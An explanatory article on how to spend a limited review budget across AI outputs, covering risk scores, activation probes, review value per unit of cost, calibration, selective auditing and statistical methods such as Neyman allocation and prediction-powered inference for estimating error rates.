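# Allocating Limited Review Effort Across AI Outputs by Estimated Risk

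## What a limited review budget is and how to spend it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce more text, code and software actions than anyone can read in full. Whoever runs such a system therefore checks only part of its output, using either people or another AI system that costs too much to run on everything. The fixed amount of checking available for a given volume of output is called the review budget. A common way to choose what to check is to have a cheap program score every item, then review the items with the highest scores.

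Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a day, 100 of them are harmful, and a reviewer has time to read 200. If the reviewer picks at random, they will read 2% of the outputs and, on average, 2 of the harmful ones. If a program instead ranks the outputs by estimated risk and 40 of the harmful ones land in the top 200, the reviewer can read all 40 in the same time. But reviewers miss things, and one who notices half of the harmful outputs they read will catch 20.

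That last figure is 100 harmful outputs times the 0.4 that the ranking brings into the queue times the 0.5 that the reviewer notices. A perfect reviewer would still catch only 40 with this ranking, and a perfect ranking would raise this reviewer's catch to only 50. Under random selection, a perfect reviewer would catch just one more harmful output per day than this one. With the current ranking and reviewer, 80 harmful outputs go out each day, of which 60 were never opened and 20 were read and passed. A better risk score could bring more of the 60 into the queue, but it wouldn't help the reviewer notice the harm in the other 20.

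Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, a study of how to pick out a language model's wrong answers, give an exact formula for the share of bad items among those that nobody reviewed:

$$\text{share bad among unreviewed} = \text{share bad overall} \times \frac{1 - \text{share of bad items reviewed}}{1 - \text{share of all items reviewed}}$$

In the example this is 1% × 0.6 / 0.98, or about 0.61%. So a ranking that beats chance twentyfold lowers the rate of harm in the unread pile from 1% to 0.61%. Both figures describe the same 40 outputs, and a vendor and a critic could each quote the one they prefer. (Gulati and Wunder call the result "residual risk", where risk means a probability alone. Elsewhere here, risk is the probability that an item is wrong or harmful multiplied by how bad that would be.)

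### What counts as one item, and who checks it

The example counts outputs, but the unit of review, which is whatever a reviewer accepts or checks as one item, could also be a word, a reasoning step, an answer, a whole conversation, an action or a component inside the model. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are messages from 1,000 conversations of ten messages each, and the 100 harmful messages are in 50 of those conversations. Then 5% of conversations contain a harmful message, compared with 1% of messages that are harmful, but the reviewer has time for only 20 conversations instead of 200 messages. Some harms are visible only in a larger unit, as when a user splits a dangerous request over several messages that each look innocent.

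The base rate is the share of all items that are truly bad before any sorting. A checker's false-negative rate is the share of truly bad items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. When the base rate is low, even a small false-positive rate can produce more flags than a reviewer can read. In the running example, an automated checker that flags 95% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones flags 95 harmful outputs and 495 harmless ones. The total of 590 is nearly three times what the reviewer can read.

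The false-negative rate also depends on which part of the process is measured. In the running example, the ranking has a rate of 60% when cut off at 200, the reviewer has a rate of 50% on the outputs they read, and the combined rate is 80%.

Such an arrangement is a cascade, a sequence of checkers in which one that takes little effort per item reviews everything and passes only selected items to one that takes more. A later stage can spend time clearing a false alarm, but it never sees the items that the first stage dropped.

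Many first stages that need little computation use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on these numbers to detect some property of the text or of the model's state. To detect wrong answers, they collect outputs whose correctness they already know, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that differs between right and wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did this for three language models answering numerical questions about company filings. In use, such a probe adds one weighted sum per answer to the computation the model already performs.

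For Qwen3-8B, one of the models, reviewing the 20% of answers that the probe rated most suspect would catch 45% of all errors. Random selection would catch 20%, and a score based on asking the model whether its own answer was true would catch 37%. This is the running example with real numbers, but with a far higher error rate. The model got about 30% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking would catch only about two thirds of the errors by reviewing a fifth of the answers. After a review guided by the probe, about 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong, by Gulati and Wunder's formula.

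A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its developers intended. Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and surface features of the text were enough for it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.625, where chance is 0.5. Probes on the trained model scored 0.73 to 0.79, so part of their apparent skill may also come from surface features. Gulati and Wunder add that a probe trained on correctness labels might track either whether an answer is correct or whether the model believes it is, and that their results don't show which.

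### The allocation rule

Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, *s* the loss if it is (its severity), *f* the chance that review fixes a harmful item, and *c* the cost of reviewing it. Left alone, the item has an expected loss of *p* × *s*, which is its risk. Review removes a fraction *f* of that. The expected loss that a check averts, per unit of reviewing cost, is the item's review value:

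$$\text{review value} = \frac{p \times s \times f}{c}$$

The rule is to rank items by this number and work down the list until the budget runs out. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose the same formula for wrong answers and test it on a purpose-built benchmark. "Risk" in their title means only *p*.

Four outputs with invented figures show how much the order depends on which factors one includes.

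| Output | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Chance review fixes it | Minutes | Review value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a meeting | 60% | $10 | 90% | 2 | $2.70 |
| Long legal memo | 30% | $1,000 | 20% | 60 | $1.00 |
| Customer refund | 10% | $200 | 90% | 1 | $18.00 |
| Command that deletes a database | 2% | $10,000 | 90% | 5 | $36.00 |

The meeting summary ranks first by chance of harm, and the deletion command ranks last. The legal memo ranks first by risk, with an expected loss of $300. But it ranks last under the full rule, because an hour of reading has only a one-in-five chance of correcting it.

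The factor *f*, which is easy to forget, covers both whether the reviewer notices the problem and whether anything can still be done about it, so *f* is zero for an irreversible action that a reviewer sees only afterwards. Intervention can also do damage. Besides human review, Gulati and Wunder study a policy in which the model redoes suspect questions several times and takes the majority answer. Redoing a question this way scores +1 if it repairs an error, −1 if it breaks a correct answer and 0 if it changes nothing. The best policy ranks questions by expected score, which differs from ranking them by probability of error because the model may get a hard question wrong however often it tries.

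If every review takes the same effort, the budget covers a fixed number of reviews, say 200, and choosing the 200 items with the highest values gives the highest possible total value. If a selection leaves out an item with a higher value than one it includes, swapping the two raises the total.

When items take different amounts of time to check, the swap may not fit the budget. Choosing what to review is then a knapsack problem, which means filling a sack of limited capacity with indivisible objects so that their total value is as high as possible. A reviewer who ranks items by value per minute is using a greedy method, taking the item that looks best at each step and never undoing a choice. Suppose ten minutes remain. A short message takes one minute to check and averts an expected loss of $2, while a code change takes ten minutes and averts an expected loss of $10. The message has twice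 the value per minute, so the greedy reviewer checks it first, has too little time left for the code change, and averts $2 of expected loss instead of $10. The shortfall can never exceed the value of the first item that did not fit, which is small when each item uses a small part of the budget.

*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared ways of setting priorities in simulations of general risk management, outside AI. Ranking items by simple scores such as probability times impact could achieve as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking them by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except at the smallest budgets, where only a few items fit. The simulations assumed that the components of risk were independent and that no risk-reducing measure affected another, so this method would probably do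 less well in practice.

The rule's weak point is that it scores each item as though it were independent of the others. Cox (2009) argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that priority lists fail to maximise the benefit whenever the benefits of different items are uncertain and correlated, and recommended choosing the whole set of items together, as an investor chooses a portfolio. AI outputs are often correlated in this way. If forty near-copies of one answer are at the top of a queue, they are probably all harmful or all harmless, so a reviewer could judge all forty by reading one.

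### Why each further review tends to buy less

When reviewers take outputs in random order, every review has the same value, a 1% chance of finding a harmful output. If they instead sort the queue from highest to lowest review value, no review is worth more than the one before it. In the running example, 20% of the first 200 outputs in the sorted queue are harmful, compared with about 0.6% of the other 9,800.

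Park and colleagues report diminishing returns from review on their benchmark, where a fixed rule determines which wrong answers a review can repair. With answers ranked by estimated review value, reviewing the top 5% repaired 9.7% of the errors, 10% repaired 17.2%, 20% repaired 28.4% and 40% repaired 44.4%. On average, each percentage point of review repaired about 1.9% of the errors over the first 5% of answers and about 0.8% between 20% and 40%.

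In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which an agency has a fixed amount of aid and can verify some candidates' true need before distributing it. They prove that each extra unit of verification helps, but less than the previous one. The best candidates to verify are those near the cut-off, because those with the highest predicted need will receive aid anyway, so verifying them seldom changes a decision. In a test on landmine data from Colombia, where mines contaminated about 10% of the land units and clearing teams could cover 10%, well-targeted verification raised the share of teams sent to contaminated land from 39% to 70%. Random verification, tested with a different prediction model, raised it only from 35% to 39%.

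Ordinary AI review is different because an unreviewed output normally goes out, so reviewers do the most good by reading the highest-scoring outputs. But some systems block those outputs automatically, and reviewing them can only release harmless ones that were blocked by mistake. In such systems, reviewers can prevent further harm only by reading outputs that scored below the blocking threshold, so the agency's answer applies again.

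Each further review tends to be worth less than the one before, but only as far as the risk score is right. If the score misses a type of harm entirely, cases of it may be clustered far down the queue, where the thousandth review would be worth more than the hundredth. The value of further reviews falls faster when reviewers are tired.

### When the order is enough

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the outputs it gives a 10% chance of harm are harmful. Many scores are useful even though they are not calibrated. A reviewer who will read exactly 200 outputs only needs to know which ones to read, and Gulati and Wunder point out that any transformation that keeps the order of the scores selects the same items. If a score reported every probability at a tenth of its true value, the queue would not change.

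This holds for a queue sorted by likelihood alone, but distorted probabilities can reverse the order when the queue also accounts for severity. For example, an item with a 50% chance of losing $100 has an expected loss of $50, and one with a 20% chance of losing $300 has an expected loss of $60, so the second should come first. A score that squares these probabilities still ranks the two correctly by likelihood, but multiplying it by the losses gives $25 and $12, which wrongly puts the first item ahead.

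A threshold requires more of the risk score. Suppose a review costs $2 of a person's time, a harmful output does $100 of damage, and review fixes half of the harmful outputs it covers. Review then pays for itself when the chance of harm is at least 4%. If outputs scored at 4% actually have a 1% chance of harm, each $2 review prevents an average of only 50 cents of damage. Park and colleagues accept that their formula measures expected benefit only if the probabilities are calibrated, the severity and fixability scales measure actual quantities rather than just rank items, and losses add up across items.

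An operator who can learn from reviews as they come in does not need calibrated confidence scores. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an expert checks every decision whose score falls below a threshold, plus a small random fraction of the rest. The threshold rises when a random check finds an error, so that the expert sees more decisions, and falls slightly when the expert finds an error below it. Over a long run, the share of errors that escape review settles at the operator's chosen target, however poor the scores are. Recalibrating the scores during the process preserves this guarantee and, in most of the paper's experiments, saves reviewing effort.

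The method fixes the share of errors that escape, though, so the number of reviews must vary to meet that target. It also assumes that the expert is never wrong and that all reviews take the same effort. And it needs many errors to adjust to, because it only guarantees that the escape rate will be within (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the number of errors of its target, where γ is the random-check rate and η is the size of each adjustment. In the running example, a γ of 2% would come close to using up the 200 reviews by itself, and with 100 harmful outputs the 1/γ term alone allows the escape rate to be 50 percentage points off target. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when errors are rare and offer a variant that instead controls unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions.

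AUROC, the usual measure of a ranking, can mislead even for a fixed queue. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given base rate, AUROC rises and falls with the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible review budget from nothing to everything. In a queue of 10,000 outputs, budgets of 200 or fewer make up only 2% of the budgets averaged. For one model on a set of school mathematics problems, they could not establish a difference in AUROC between a probe and the model's own verdict on its answers, but at a 5% review budget the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

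### Four things a score may estimate

People tend to call the scores they use to direct review "risk scores", whatever the scores measure. Most estimate one of four things: how likely an item is to be wrong, how much is at stake, how strongly the item influences a result, or how unusual it is.

Most probes and classifiers, and measures of a model's uncertainty, are meant to estimate how likely an output is to be wrong. Uncertainty is an imperfect stand-in for that likelihood, because a model that misreads a table the same way every time looks certain. Wang took every question a model had got wrong and a sample of those it had got right, asked the model each one eight more times, and called the original answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On the harder of two question sets, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Even a perfect estimate of likelihood would rank the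 meeting summary in the table above ahead of the deleted database, because it leaves out how much harm an error would do.

A stakes score estimates how bad an error would be. Medical advice and bank transfers score higher than limericks. Sorting by stakes alone fills the review queue with important outputs, most of which are fine.

An importance measure quantifies influence, which is how much a part of an output or network affects a chosen result. One common method is to remove or change the part and see whether the result changes. A whole answer may depend on a reasoning step that is sound, so high influence doesn't mean there is an error to fix. Influence does help estimate how severe an error would be for the larger whole, because an error in a step that nothing later relies on does little harm.

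Unusualness is distance from what the system normally produces or receives. A request in a rare dialect is unusual even if it is harmless, while a mistake that the model makes a thousand times a day is normal. The formula for review value includes likelihood and stakes, and influence can inform one of them, but unusualness has no term of its own. It is probably most useful as a warning that the other scores may be less reliable. When Gulati and Wunder moved their probes from one set of mathematics problems to another, also changing some technical settings, every probe ranked errors less well than one trained on the new set. This held for all three models and in both directions.

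## Ranking wrong answers for checking

When reviewers check whole answers, the simplest method is to check those with the lowest model confidence. dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, tested this on tweets about sixteen natural disasters. Four language models labelled each tweet, for instance by its usefulness for humanitarian aid, and then estimated the probability that each label was right. If a disaster manager corrected the 20% of labels with the lowest estimates, final accuracy would be higher than if they corrected a random 20% in 63 of the 64 combinations of model and disaster.

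The gain varied a lot. GPT-4o labelled 76% of the tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu correctly, and the check would have raised this to 92% by catching about two thirds of the errors. For GPT-4o mini on tweets about an earthquake in California, the check would have raised accuracy from 74% to 80% by catching less than a quarter of the errors, compared with a fifth for a random check. A quicker method, in which the model picks the doubtful labels out of a list of up to 100, was less reliable because the model's choices often changed when the researchers shuffled the list.

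A model's confidence is least useful for finding the errors that readers are least likely to question. Wang asked each model whether its own answers about company filings were true, and used the responses to choose 20% of the answers for checking. This caught about a third of all wrong answers, but only 7 to 23% of the confidently wrong ones, meaning those the model repeated in all eight reruns. The 7% result was much worse than chance, since checking a random 20% of answers would catch about 20% of these errors. A probe caught 26 to 40% of them.

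The tweet study involved no disaster managers, and its figures assume that reviewers correct every wrong label they check. Dela Cruz and colleagues call this assumption probably too optimistic. Park and colleagues, whose formula for review value appears in the previous section, built a benchmark around it, asking how much harm would remain if a ranking found wrong answers almost perfectly but a reviewer could repair only some of them.

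### Two queues for the same budget

The benchmark has 720 answers based on 120 facts from two public datasets: TAT-QA, which has questions about tables and text in company reports, and SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with evidence. Half the answers are correct. The researchers planted errors of five types in the other half. The correct answers match the wrong ones in style, so a ranking can't succeed just by picking longer or more assertive answers.

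Park and colleagues assigned each type of error a severity and a repairability factor by hand. Repairability corresponds to *f*, the chance that review fixes the item. It is the product of two ratings between 0 and 1: how explicitly the evidence shows what needs to change, and how clear and unique the correction is. A wrong number gets 1 on both ratings because the right number is in the table. A scope distortion, an answer that claims more than its evidence covers, gets 0.3 on both because the evidence may show that the claim is too broad without showing how narrow it should be.

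| Planted error | Repairability | Severity | Product | Repairable under the benchmark's rules | Left unreviewed by the review-value queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 60 of 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction ("rose" for "fell") | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 60 of 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 32 of 60 | 78% |
| Conclusion that does not match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 of 120 | 63% |
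| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

The study compares two review queues. Both use the same estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong, based on how well it agrees with its source. The probability queue ranks answers by that estimate alone. The review-value queue ranks them by the estimate multiplied by the repairability and severity of the guessed error type. All reviews take the same effort.

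Suppose one answer has an error probability of 0.9 and seems to contain a scope distortion, while another has an error probability of 0.6 and seems to contain a wrong number. The probability queue puts the scope distortion first. The review-value queue puts the wrong number first, because the wrong number scores 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 and the scope distortion scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16.

The two main outcome measures are the share of wrong answers left unreviewed and the share still exposed after repair, which also includes wrong answers that the reviewer opened but couldn't correct. Fixed rules simulate the reviewer by deciding which wrong answers can be corrected. For example, a wrong number is repairable if the evidence contains the right one, but scope distortions and mismatched conclusions are never repairable.

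A 20% budget allows 144 reviews, so at least 216 of the 360 wrong answers, a share of 0.600, must go unreviewed under any ranking. Averaged over 32 runs, the probability queue left 0.605 unreviewed and the review-value queue 0.600, both at or near that minimum. But the share of wrong answers still exposed after repair was 0.881 for the probability queue and 0.716 for the review-value queue. About 43 of the wrong answers reviewed from the probability queue were repairable, compared with 102 from the review-value queue. Random selection would reach about 32 repairable errors, so the probability queue led to only a third more repairs than random selection, although it found twice as many wrong answers.

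The review-value queue did worse on severity. Most of its budget went to errors that are easy to fix and mostly minor, and in the run shown in the table, it left every scope distortion unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by its severity, the share left unreviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668.

### If the reviewer may withhold an answer

The repair measure doesn't count the benefit of withholding an answer. A reviewer who notices that an answer overstates its evidence may not need to find the right wording if they are allowed to withhold the answer. If withholding averts the whole loss, the repairability factor becomes 1 for every type of error. The scope distortion in the example then scores 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8 and the wrong number still scores 0.6, so their order reverses.

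Withholding a wrong answer may avert only part of the loss, because a user who gets no answer also loses something. In this example, the scope distortion still ranks first as long as withholding it averts more than a third of the loss.

The benchmark's results show the same reversal across the whole queue. If a reviewer can withhold any wrong answer without incurring any loss, the severity-weighted share left unreviewed equals the share of the loss that remains. The probability queue then does better, with 0.549 against 0.668.

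Park and colleagues also built a reference queue from the true labels, sorting the wrong answers by severity alone, and here the contrast is even sharper. After repair, this queue left 97.7% of wrong answers exposed because it filled the budget with mismatched conclusions that the rules treat as unrepairable. For a reviewer who can withhold answers, no queue could do better, and the counts in the table imply that it would leave only about 43% of the severity-weighted loss.

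Social media companies have long run queues of this second kind. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it chooses which posts its human reviewers see first mainly by their severity, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break the rules. Moderators can take a post down without correcting it, so how easy it is to correct matters little.

Before choosing a ranking, an operator has to decide what reviewers are allowed to do. A newspaper that can delay a story and a help desk that must reply within a minute might need different review queues even if they use the same error detector.

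### How much of the result survives

The main weakness of the benchmark is that the same people wrote the repairability factors and the rules that decide what counts as repaired. The rules don't reuse the factors' numbers, but the table's two columns put the error types in almost the same order. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the errors links the factors to the rules. Once the review-value queue could predict the type of error, it was almost bound to win on exposure after repair.

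About a third of the gap between the two queues arises because the probability queue did worse than a random draw of wrong answers would have. A queue filled at random from all 360 wrong answers would include about 64 repairable ones and leave a share of 0.823 exposed. The probability queue included only 43, so its error estimates happened to favour answers that nobody could repair under the rules.

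The study also tested ranking by confidence alone, which showed the same effect. It left 0.793 of the wrong answers unreviewed, hardly better than random selection. But most of those it found were repairable, so it left 0.823 exposed after repair, less than the probability queue did. This result is probably weak evidence of how confidence would work in practice, because the errors were planted and not the model's own mistakes.

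Some of the gap came from the wording of the answers. When the researchers reworded the answers to remove telltale phrases, the probability queue improved to 0.798 while the review-value queue stayed at about 0.721, which cut the difference by more than half.

The full review-value formula's advantage over ranking by error probability alone shrank further in a pilot with 200 answers, where a large language model estimated the probabilities. Ranking by probability alone left 0.750 of the wrong answers exposed after repair and the full formula left 0.720, a difference of three wrong answers out of 100. Multiplying probability by repairability but not severity lowered the share to 0.640, because the severity factor moves harder-to-repair errors up the queue. However, the full formula reduced severity-weighted exposure in the pilot from 0.688 to 0.643, so the increase in the main experiment is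 not inevitable with this method.

The pilot also suggests that the repairability factor is not the only reason scope distortions are missed, because ranking by the language model's estimates alone left all 17 unreviewed.

Park and colleagues tested their hand-set ratings by changing them at random. With changes of up to 0.1, the review-value queue left fewer wrong answers exposed after repair in all 1,000 trials. It did so in 94.3% of trials with changes of up to 0.2, and in 84.3% with changes of up to 0.3. Raising all the ratings by 0.2 was more damaging, and the review-value queue left 0.888 exposed, slightly more than the probability queue's 0.881.

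This happens because a mismatched conclusion's score rises from 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 to 0.7 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.26, which puts it ahead of a wrong number, whose ratings are already at their maximum of 1. The queue then fills with errors whose repair earns no credit.

Some evidence suggests that the rating for mismatched conclusions is too low. In a separate pilot of repairs to 100 answers, 73% of mismatched conclusions counted as successfully repaired, far above the factor of 0.20. Park and colleagues caution that correcting an answer can be hard to distinguish from declining to give one. But if the factor were 0.73, mismatched conclusions would have the highest product in the table, at 2.19.

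Changing the share of wrong answers weakened the result less. Half of the answers in the benchmark are wrong, far more than most operators would tolerate. When the researchers lowered the share to 5%, the review-value queue still left fewer wrong answers exposed after repair (0.551 compared with 0.632), and it kept its advantage at every rate they tried up to 30%.

No human reviewed anything in the study, so the factors remain guesses about what reviewers can do. Other measurements support the idea that reviewers' ability varies by type of error, though perhaps less than the table assumes. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), language models that reviewed work in a separate session from the one that produced it detected 48% of factual errors and 13% of contextual ones, a ratio of less than four to one. The table's ratio between wrong numbers and scope distortions is eleven to one. The paper's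 figures measure only detection, and an attempt to correct a detected error can still fail.

Results on planted errors also call for caution. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting false statements by language models, warns that performance on synthetic errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. It did carry over in *HalluPeer* (2026), where a detector trained only on errors planted in scientific peer reviews found all 20 genuine errors that the researchers had identified in a set of 1,161 real reviews. But the detector also had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms, so someone would have to check nearly a quarter of the set to find those 20 errors. Neither result shows whether natural errors are as easy to repair as planted ones.

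Gulati and Wunder provide better evidence on that question, because the errors in their study were the models' own and nobody set by hand how repairable they were. Llama 3.1 8B redid 1,308 school mathematics problems, taking a majority vote over five new answers to each. This corrected 120 of its roughly 229 original errors, leaving nearly half uncorrected, and made 28 correct answers wrong.

Suppose there is only enough computing time to redo 10% of the problems, or 131. Redoing a random selection of the wrong answers identified by a perfect error detector would yield about 69 of the 120 repairs, while knowing in advance which answers would improve could yield all 120. The probe that Gulati and Wunder used, which predicts whether an answer is correct, achieved 26% of the possible gain over random selection, and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, which made fewer errors.

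So it is still true that even a perfect estimate of which answers are wrong can be a poor guide to which ones to review. But the size of the benchmark's improvement and its order of error types don't apply in practice. It is also unclear whether an operator could estimate repairability well enough in advance to benefit from it.

Research on social programmes suggests that this last step is hard. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials, including grants to poor households in India, acupuncture for headaches and smaller school classes. They compared helping people with the worst predicted outcomes to helping those predicted to benefit most. Targeting by benefit did much better when they simulated accurate predictions of benefit by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance.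 But in most of the trials, the information available about each person was not enough to predict benefit accurately.

An operator who records only whether answers were wrong would have the same problem, because estimating repairability also requires a record of what reviewers did with each wrong answer and whether it worked. Park and colleagues likewise say that future work should test their hand-set factors against measurements of human review, or replace them.

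## Spending human labels to measure error rates rather than catch errors

An operator who wants to know how often an AI system is wrong should allocate review effort differently from one who wants to catch as many errors as possible. Suppose a risk score splits 10,000 outputs into a low-risk group of 9,000, where 1% are wrong, and a high-risk group of 1,000, where 30% are wrong. The groups contain 90 and 300 errors, so the overall error rate is 3.9%. Assume for now that reviewers have time to read 500 outputs and notice every error in them.

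To catch errors, reviewers should read only high-risk outputs, where they will find about 150 errors. But they would learn nothing about the other 90% of outputs, so they couldn't tell whether the overall error rate is 4% or 10%.

Neyman allocation, a rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It allocates reviews to each group in proportion to the group's size times its standard deviation, a measure of how much its items differ. When items are either right or wrong and a share *p* is wrong, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Size times standard deviation is 9,000 × 0.0995 = 895 for the low-risk group and 1,000 × 0.458 = 458 for the high-risk group. The low-risk group therefore gets 895/1,353 of the budget, or 331 reviews, and the high-risk group gets 169. Reviewers find about 3 errors in the low-risk group and 51 in the high-risk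 group.

| Plan for 500 reviews | Low-risk | High-risk | Errors found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk outputs only | 0 | 500 | 150 | No estimate possible |
| Mostly high-risk outputs | 100 | 400 | 121 | 0.91 points |
| Simple random sample | about 450 | about 50 | 20 | 0.84 points |
| Neyman allocation | 331 | 169 | 54 | 0.58 points |

The standard error, given here in percentage points, is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. A simple random sample would need about 1,000 reviews to match the precision of Neyman allocation. However, Neyman allocation misses 96 errors that the same reviewers could have caught.

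The two aims conflict even more when a group is almost entirely wrong. If 99% of the high-risk outputs were wrong, reviewers trying to catch errors would read only those. Neyman allocation would give the group only 50 of the 500 reviews, because a small sample is enough to show that nearly all of its outputs are wrong.

With either plan, the raw count is misleading. Finding 54 errors in 500 reviews gives an error rate of 10.8%, nearly three times the true rate. To correct for this, the operator has to weight each group's rate by its share of the output: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

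### Correcting an AI grader with a few human labels

Human labels go further if an AI grader, a program that rates outputs automatically, has already rated everything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two. For an error rate, the method has three steps, shown here with invented figures:

1. The grader rates all 10,000 outputs and marks 5.0% of them wrong.
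2. Reviewers check a random 500. They find 20 errors, but the grader marked 26 of the same 500 outputs wrong, so it overstates the error rate by 6 in 500, or 1.2 percentage points.
3. The operator subtracts this bias from the grader's overall figure, which gives 3.8%.

In general form, for *N* outputs and *n* reviewed ones:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \text{AI rating} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{reviewed}} (\text{human label} - \text{AI rating})$$

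The correction removes the grader's bias on average, even if the grader is inaccurate. It adds more precision when the grader and the reviewers disagree less often. If they disagree on 12 of the 500 outputs (9 false alarms and 3 misses), the standard error is 0.67 points, compared with 0.85 for the human labels alone.

Rare errors make it harder for a grader to help. A grader that is right 95% of the time would disagree with the reviewers on about 25 of the 500 outputs, and the standard error would rise to about 0.97 points, higher than if the operator had ignored the grader. Only 4% of the outputs are wrong, so marking every output correct would produce fewer disagreements with the reviewers than using this grader.

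A later version, *PPI++* (2023), solves the problem by giving the grader a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1. The estimate is the human average plus λ times the difference between the grader's average over all outputs and its average over the reviewed ones. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the example with 12 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 0.58 points. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) claims that poor predictions merely fail to improve the estimate, but this is true only if the weight is tuned.

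Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the original PPI formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s, as Angelopoulos and colleagues had noted for averages. Mozer also warns about comparisons between groups. Suppose the grader overstates the error rate by 1 point for an old model and 3 points for a new one. Subtracting the same pooled correction from both rates leaves the comparison wrong by 2 points, however many labels the reviewers add, so each model needs its own correction. The method also assumes that the grader was not trained on the labels used to correct it.

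### Learning where the AI is unreliable

To use Neyman allocation, an operator must know how variable each group is before anyone has checked it. A pilot study could measure this, but it would use up labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a policy that estimates the variability while it uses the label budget. The groups can be survey questions, products or types of customer complaint, and the policy aims for a good estimate for every group, with more weight on the important ones.

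The policy starts with a few labels for each group, three in the experiments. It uses them to fit the group's λ and to calculate what Ye and colleagues call rectification difficulty, *A*, the variance left in the human labels after the AI correction. If every *A* were known, the best number of labels for a group would be proportional to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the group's importance and *c* is the cost of one label. Since the true values are unknown, the policy gives each group a score:

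$$\text{score} = \frac{w \times (\text{estimated } A + \text{bonus})}{c \times n^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of labels the group already has. The estimate's variance is *A*/*n*, so one more label reduces it by roughly *A*/*n*². If two groups have ten labels each and difficulties of 4 and 1, the next label reduces the variance by about 0.04 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. The bonus is larger for groups with few labels, so that a group whose first labels happened to agree is still labeled again. The policy adds one label to the group with the highest score, updates that group's figures and repeats until the budget runs out.

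Ye and colleagues compared this policy with uniform allocation, which gives every group the same number of labels, using the PPI++ estimate for both. In simulations with 100 artificial survey questions, the policy matched the accuracy of uniform allocation with 17.9 to 22.7% fewer human labels. They also tested it on real data from 68 questions in Twin-2K-500, a survey whose respondents each have a "digital twin", a language model that predicts their answers from their profile. With GPT-4.1-mini as the twin, the policy saved only 2.5 to 4.5% of labels, and only with budgets of about 2,000 labels or more. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, uniform allocation was more accurate.

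Better allocation could save few labels in the real survey because its questions differed too little. Even an allocation based on the true difficulties would have needed only about a tenth fewer labels than the usual practice of surveying people without AI. The AI didn't help much either, since it predicted the same answer for everyone on 21 of the 68 questions. When Ye and colleagues invented differences in importance and cost that coincided with differences in difficulty, the policy's error was up to 40% lower than with uniform allocation.

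The losses at small budgets came mainly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few answers to such a question are nearly all "yes", its estimated variance drops and the policy starts collecting answers to other questions while the average is still inaccurate. This would probably be a bigger problem when checking AI outputs for errors. In a group where 1% of outputs are wrong, the first three labels will all be "correct" 97% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero. Ye and colleagues list content moderation and output auditing as possible uses but did not test either.

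### Dividing a budget between weak and strong raters

Ye and colleagues treat AI ratings as practically free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, include their cost. A weak rater scores every item, and a strong rater, either a person or a better model, scores a fraction of them. If that fraction is the same for all items, the best value is

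$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of weak rating}}{\text{cost of strong rating}} \times \frac{D}{V - D}}$$

where *V* is the variance of the strong ratings and *D* is the average squared difference between the two raters. In the example with 12 disagreements, *D* is 0.024 and *V* is 0.0384. If an AI rating costs one cent and a human label costs a dollar, people should label about 13% of the outputs, and the total cost of reaching a given precision is about 27% lower than with human labels alone. Once *D* comes close to *V*, the weak rater is no longer worth its cent and the strong rater should score everything.

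The same budget can give a more precise estimate if the weak rater is more reliable on some items than on others. The best probability of sending an item to the strong rater is proportional to the square root of the expected squared disagreement between the two raters on that item, capped at 100%. This rule is Neyman allocation applied to single items.

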